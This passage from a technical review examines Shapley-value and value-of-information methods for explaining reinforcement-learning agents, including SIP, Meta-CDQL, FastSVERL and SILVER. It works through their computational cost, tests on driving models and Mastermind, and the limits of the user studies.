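The first row is the two-lane example. In the last row, X might be a poor-quality reading of Y. X is then worth 1 to an agent that knows nothing else but is useless to one that already knows Y. An engineer could not tell from the shares alone which situation applied.

The remedy is to report the interaction as well. With two features, this takes one extra number, shown in the last column. The number of possible interactions grows quickly with more features, and ten features have 1,013. A developer can report only the 45 pairs, but this would miss features that are useful only in threes. The Shapley value loses information because it is a summary, as do other attribution methods that give one number per feature.

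### Actions that serve a distant goal

Baier, Keane and colleagues object in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (AAAI 2026) that attributions can identify the features that influenced an action without explaining what the action was for. Attributions also don't show how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. They point to methods from automated planning that link each action to the later steps it makes possible. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly notes that feature-level methods often explain low-level features rather than high-level decisions.

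The value of information partly answers this objection, because it measures expected return over the whole run. But a feature's share doesn't show which later decision depends on the information, so a developer would have to compare the informed and uninformed agents' plans to find out.

Beechey and colleagues also caution that Shapley values do not reveal an agent's internal reasoning. In their small version of the game Minesweeper, unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome shares. One possible reason was that seeing these squares unopened made the agent more likely to open them, but the outcome shares alone could not establish this. To check, they calculated each square's contribution to the probability of opening it, and found that the contributions were positive.

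Rachum and colleagues raise a related problem with recurring behaviour. They imagine a music recommender that plays "The Final Countdown" for 10% of requests. Each choice may look reasonable, so explaining one would not reveal the fault. They propose measuring how strongly a policy shows a pattern of behaviour, then adapting SVERL to divide that measure among the features. They have not implemented this.

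### Choosing a method by its purpose

The best score depends on the decision it has to inform:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Which single sensor should we install in an agent that has none? | Single-feature score |
| Which single sensor can we remove from an agent that has them all? | Leave-one-out score |
| What is a sensor worth if the others often fail? | Average marginal contribution at the actual failure rate |
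| How much of the total gain belongs to each feature? | Shapley value |
| How would the agent respond to a small change in an input? | Runs of the policy on nearby inputs, or a gradient |
| Which features were enough to guarantee an action? | Minimal sufficient sets |
| Which parts of a screen might matter to the agent? | Perturbation saliency, followed by changes to the game itself |

In the two-lane example, suppose that a car has sensors for both X and Y, and that keeping the sensor for X costs 0.7. The engineer should keep it, because the car would lose 1 without it, but X's Shapley value of 0.5 suggests removing it. For a car with no sensors, a sensor for X alone would add nothing, but the same Shapley value would make it look worth buying at a price of 0.3.

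A leave-one-out score applies only to the next removal. If two sensors are identical, each scores zero, but removing both loses the full value of 4. An engineer removing several sensors therefore needs to recalculate the scores after each removal or compare complete sets of sensors directly. The relevant return is the re-optimised agent's if the developers will compute a new policy after the removal, and the existing policy's otherwise.

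Calculating exact Shapley values requires the value of every set of features. With those values, developers can also work out the single-feature, leave-one-out and Banzhaf scores, and all the interactions, without solving any more models.

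## Computing the values, and what the tests show

Each additional feature doubles the number of sets that an exact calculation has to value. For a re-optimised agent, every set except the empty one is a new planning problem. The table gives the total planning time if each set takes one second.

| Features | Sets | Orders | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 16 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 | 17 minutes |
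| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 12 days |

A developer can save work by first removing any features that a diagram shows to be null players. Each removal halves the number of sets and leaves the other shares unchanged. A fixed policy needs no new planning, but the developer must still average its behaviour over the compatible states for every set.

### Sampling the orders

Beechey and colleagues write the Shapley value as an expected value over random orders of the features. A developer can therefore estimate a feature's share by averaging what the feature adds in a sample of orders.

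In the two-lane example, X adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. If X comes first in six of ten sampled orders, the estimates are 0.4 for X and 3.6 for Y, compared with exact shares of 0.5 and 3.5. The estimates still add up to 4 because the contributions in each order add up to 4.

For a re-optimised agent, every contribution lies between 0 and the total v(F). The standard error of an average over m orders is therefore at most v(F)/(2√m), however many features there are. With 100 orders, it is at most 5% of the total. For 20 features, each order passes through 19 sets between the empty set and the full one, so 100 orders require evaluating at most 1,902 sets instead of more than a million. If each evaluation takes one second, the whole calculation takes about half an hour.

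Sampling 100 orders may not be accurate enough for small shares. If 20 features are useful only together, each feature's share is 5% of the total, and an estimate from 100 orders has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

### Solving the models in advance

For small models, Mahmud and colleagues plan before the agent is in use. They build SIP's combined model for each set of features and solve it with SARSOP, a planner that concentrates on the beliefs an agent is likely to reach if it acts well. Under KS, where the information lasts exactly K steps, the combined model needs a copy of every state for each value of the counter from 0 to K. Under GE, where the duration is random, it needs only two copies, one for the mirror and one for the original. With 36 states and K = 6, the combined model has 252 states under KS and 72 under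 GE.

SARSOP's solution is a list of vectors, each giving one plan's expected return from every state. To find the agent's best expected return at a belief, we average each vector over the belief and take the highest result. In the two-lane example, the vector for waiting is 0 in every state, and the vector for going is 10 if both lanes are clear and −10 otherwise. At the car's belief these average 0 and −2, so the car waits. This calculation is fast enough to repeat while a car is driving, even if the planning took much longer.

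In the tests, KS took longer to prepare than GE, and its planning time rose steeply as K increased from 2 to 10. MY needs no new planning but runs its simulations when someone asks for an explanation, so it was the slowest mode at that stage.

### Meta-CDQL: one network for every set

SARSOP's vectors need one number per state, which is impossible if the states include exact positions and speeds. For such problems, Mahmud and colleagues propose Meta-CDQL. It is based on deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns from simulated runs to estimate the expected return of each action. A single network covers every set of features, and a companion network turns the agent's history into a representation of its belief. Training repeats three steps:

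1. Run the original policy in a simulator to reach a realistic history and state.
2. Choose a set of features at random and reveal their values from that point, for K steps under KS or for a random time under GE.
3. Adjust the networks so that the estimate for each action moves closer to the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.

Three extra terms apply when the chosen set is empty. They penalise the new networks for estimating returns that differ from the original network's, for representing the belief differently, and for representing it in a way that would change the original network's estimates. The method calculates the value of information by subtracting the original network's estimate from the new one's, so if the two estimates differed when nothing was revealed, the empty set would appear to have a value.

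Meta-CDQL avoids solving a separate planning problem for each set of features, but Shapley's formula still needs an estimate for every set at each belief. Errors in the network can also make contributions negative, which cannot happen with the exact value of information for a re-optimised agent.

### Tests on four driving models

Mahmud and colleagues tested both approaches on four models of a car: turning left without a protecting signal, crossing an intersection, meeting an oncoming vehicle at a traffic light, and meeting a pedestrian. The models have 12, 12, 24 and 36 states. If every combination of feature values is a state, the two smaller models have at most three features and the other two at most four. Each model would then have no more than 16 sets of features to solve, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the method works with many features.

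Consistency was measured by preparing the explanations 30 times and calculating how far each run's results were from the average. The score is minus the logarithm of the mean squared deviation, so a higher score means more consistent results. The table gives the scores for the value of information.

| Mode and method | Left turn | Crossroads | Traffic light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, SARSOP | 4.0 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
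| GE, SARSOP | 35.5 | 35.4 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| MY, simulation of the SARSOP policy | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| KS, Meta-CDQL | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| GE, Meta-CDQL | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Scores above 35 mean the runs were practically identical. For KS and GE, Meta-CDQL was less consistent than SARSOP on every model. Mahmud and colleagues suggest averaging several networks to reduce the variation. For MY, more simulated runs would reduce the variation.

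The paper also states that the influence of information (IoI) was less consistent than the value of information. Its figures for KS and GE show IoI as less consistent in only four of 16 comparisons and more consistent in nine. The comparison means little anyway, because the two quantities have different units and the consistency score depends on the units.

Consistent values can still be wrong, since all 30 networks might overestimate the same feature's value. SARSOP can solve these models, so Mahmud and colleagues could have compared the networks' values with SARSOP's, but they did not. Their paper instead reports that the network chose the same action as the original policy 91.3% to 98.9% of the time with the term that keeps the estimated returns close to the original, and 88.0% to 96.5% without it. The higher agreement shows that the term works, but not that the network's values are right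 when it reveals features.

Another test measured how well the value of information at the start of a run predicts which features will influence the agent's behaviour during it. The rank correlation between the value and the size of the influence ranged from 0.42 (MY at the crossroads) to 0.89 (GE on the left turn). A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. The test left out the sign of the influence, so it doesn't show whether the information made the behaviour more or less likely. Both rankings also come from the same model's expected returns, so they aren't independent evidence.

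The ranking of features by value depends on how the agent receives the information. The next table compares the rankings from the three modes using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the number of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

| Modes compared | Left turn | Crossroads | Traffic light | Pedestrian |
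|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS and GE | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| KS and MY | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| GE and MY | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.19 means that KS and MY put about 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for random rankings. The modes agreed more on influence, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.98.

Mahmud and colleagues say the differences arise because only KS guarantees information for several steps. This fits the pedestrian model, where GE and MY agree much better with each other than with KS, but not the crossroads, where GE's value ranking is closer to KS's than to MY's. A developer who wants to use MY to save planning time should therefore first check that it gives similar rankings to KS on their model.

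### The test vehicle

The autonomous car's decision module chooses when to go, stop, edge forward or turn. It uses about 20 POMDPs, each handling one kind of interaction, such as with a pedestrian, another vehicle or a traffic light. Mahmud and colleagues' system produces 10 explanations per second for each POMDP, about 200 per second in total, and uses them to draw the question marks on the developers' display.

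For the traffic light that had just turned green, the bright mark correctly reflected the car's new uncertainty. But this is a single scene, which they chose because it was easy to illustrate. They say the display helps developers find faults, but they don't report how many faults it revealed or how often it misled anyone.

Using many small POMDPs makes the planning feasible, but it can distort the shares when a decision depends on features in separate models. Suppose one model of the two-lane car covers only lane X and another covers only lane Y. In each model, going is worth +10 if that lane is clear and −10 if it is blocked. Learning about X is then worth 2 and learning about Y is worth 5, instead of the correct shares of 0.5 and 3.5, because neither model can represent that the car needs both lanes to be clear.

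### FastSVERL: learning the shares for a fixed policy

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, by Daniel Beechey and Özgür Şimşek, introduces FastSVERL, a faster method for estimating Shapley values in SVERL's three games. It trains one network to estimate the characteristic function and another to estimate the Shapley values. Beechey and Şimşek rejected sampling because a developer would have to repeat it for every state and whenever the policy changed.

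In the behaviour game, the characteristic network receives a state with each hidden feature set to a value that never occurs. It learns to predict the probability that the agent would take an action given the whole state. SVERL's averaged policy minimises the squared error, so the network learns to reproduce that policy. For the two-lane car, when the input shows only that X is clear, the correct answer is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so the network learns to predict 0.5.

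The Shapley network receives a state and produces one share for each feature. Training adjusts the shares so that, for randomly chosen sets C, the shares of the features in C add up as nearly as possible to v(C) − v(∅). The method then adds the same amount to every share to make the total correct. In the two-lane car's outcome game, this fit gives 0.8 to X and 3.2 to Y. These add up to 4 but should add up to 4.8, so the correction adds 0.4 to each. The results, 1.2 and 3.6, are the exact Shapley values. If the network is inaccurate, the correction still fixes the total, but it can give credit to null players.

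The outcome game takes more work, because each value depends on what happens after the agent acts with partial information. In the small version of Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, a direct approach would evaluate 256 × 53 = 13,568 separate policies. FastSVERL trains one network for all of them, which takes the state to be explained and the visible features as extra inputs.

### FastSVERL's accuracy and cost

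In small Mastermind, Beechey and Şimşek could compare the estimates with exact values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour and outcome characteristic functions and for the outcome shares. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which could still reverse the order of two features with similar shares. Errors also accumulated, since the Shapley network was less accurate when it learned from another network's estimates than from exact values.

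In tests on grids with different numbers of dimensions, the training needed for the behaviour game grew roughly as a power of the number of states when the number of features was fixed. Adding features made little difference if the number of states stayed the same. In most problems, though, adding features also adds states. Ten features with two values each can produce 1,024 states, and 20 can produce more than a million.

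In larger versions of Mastermind, the amount of training needed for behaviour explanations barely changed. The table gives averages over 10 runs.

| Features | States, at least | Sets of features | Updates, characteristic network | Updates, Shapley network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 17 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.1 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
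| 36 | 280 billion | 69 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

These figures show that training settles, but they can't confirm that the shares are correct, because nobody can calculate the exact values for comparison. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge this and instead examine one position from the largest game. The agent has made four guesses at a four-letter code and is about to guess CCCB. The estimated shares give most of the credit to guesses 2 to 4 and almost none to guess 1, which Beechey and Şimşek call redundant.

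Guess 1 is not redundant. Guesses 2 to 4 establish that the code contains one B and three Cs, and that B is not in the first or second place, which leaves CCBC and CCCB. Guess 1 was AACA, and its clue shows that one letter, which must be the C, was in the right place. Only this clue rules out CCBC. The agent may have chosen CCCB without using the clue, or its later guesses may have depended on the clue and so carry the same information. The network's estimate may also be wrong. The example therefore can't confirm that the approximation works.

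### Old data and changing policies

FastSVERL needs states from the policy it explains, but collecting them in new runs can take a lot of resources. Beechey and Şimşek instead reuse states from earlier in the agent's training. They weight each state by the probability of the recorded action under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that took it. In a small version of Mastermind, this reduced the error in the behaviour game but was less accurate than using new data.

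It is not clear why the weights help. Suppose the old policy turned left half the time in some state, and the current policy turns left nine times in ten. The weight is 1.8 for a recorded left turn and 0.2 for a right turn, which average 1. The network's target depends only on the state, so on average the state counts as much as it would without weights, even if the current policy visits it far less often. The benefit may come from states where the old policy almost never took the action the current one prefers. A limited record of those states will usually contain only actions with low weights, so those states will count for less.

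Beechey and Şimşek explain an agent while it is still learning by training the explanation networks alongside its policy. They tested this on the prediction game. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error rose sharply when the agent's performance improved quickly, but with 10 or 50 it stayed relatively low. Keeping explanations current may therefore require many more updates than training the agent does.

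The Shapley network can also be trained without the characteristic network. For each set of visible features, it learns from the policy's action in one randomly chosen state that matches them. Individual examples are noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In small Mastermind, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact characteristic values. It requires a way to draw matching states, which is harder when the agent has rarely or never seen the same combination of features twice.

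FastSVERL explains a fixed policy, but its Shapley network can learn from any characteristic function. In principle, a developer could train it on Meta-CDQL's estimates and avoid summing over every set of features at each belief.

### SILVER: turning shares into a simpler policy

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, use Shapley values to convert a neural network's policy into one that people can read. Their method, SILVER, calculates the features' behaviour shares in many states and groups states with similar shares, one group for each action. It then finds states on the boundaries between groups and fits a linear rule to them. Qian and Zhao (2026) say in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* that this works for simple tasks with two actions, but that the groups become ambiguous with more actions.

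Qian and Zhao therefore run the original policy on each boundary state to see which action it selects. They tested this version on two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man with 9 actions and Road Runner with 18, using agents trained with three learning algorithms. With one boundary state for each pair of actions, the simple models had only 36 examples to learn from in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 in Road Runner. The best simple models were usually decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions.

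Some trees scored slightly higher than the agents they came from, but a high score doesn't make a tree a good explanation. One Road Runner tree outperformed its agent while choosing the same action in only 54.7% of states, so it was effectively a different agent. A logistic regression for Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action as its agent in 82.9% of states but played badly, perhaps because it made mistakes in the states where they mattered most.

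The trees are also hard to interpret because a network first compressed the screen into 16 numbers with no stated meaning. A typical rule checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, and a reader can follow it without learning whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or chasing a pellet.

Qian and Zhao suggest extending the method to language models, with the prompt as the observation and each output token (a word or part of a word) as an action. A 100-word prompt has about 10³⁰ subsets of words, so an exact calculation would be impossible.

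### Do the explanations help people?

Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. Each participant saw a decision tree and states from Ms. Pac-Man, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. After four trials, they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and Zhao write in their abstract that the method substantially improves people's understanding of the agent. But the task measures whether people can follow a tree, not whether they can predict the original agent. The study also used only one kind of model, so it can't show whether Shapley values produce more useful trees than other methods.

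Mahmud and colleagues leave extensive user studies of SIP to future work. To support their approach, they cite earlier studies in which people strongly preferred explanations based on expected return, but people can prefer an explanation without understanding the agent any better. Beechey and Şimşek also say that FastSVERL still needs user studies and trials in real systems. Guo and colleagues measured people's performance in their house-price experiment, with mixed results, but participants did not have to predict or correct an agent.

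A more direct test could use the faulty car that sees both lanes but ignores X. Some engineers would receive only the car's driving records, and others would also receive both sets of shares. The researchers would compare how many engineers in each group found the fault and how long they took.
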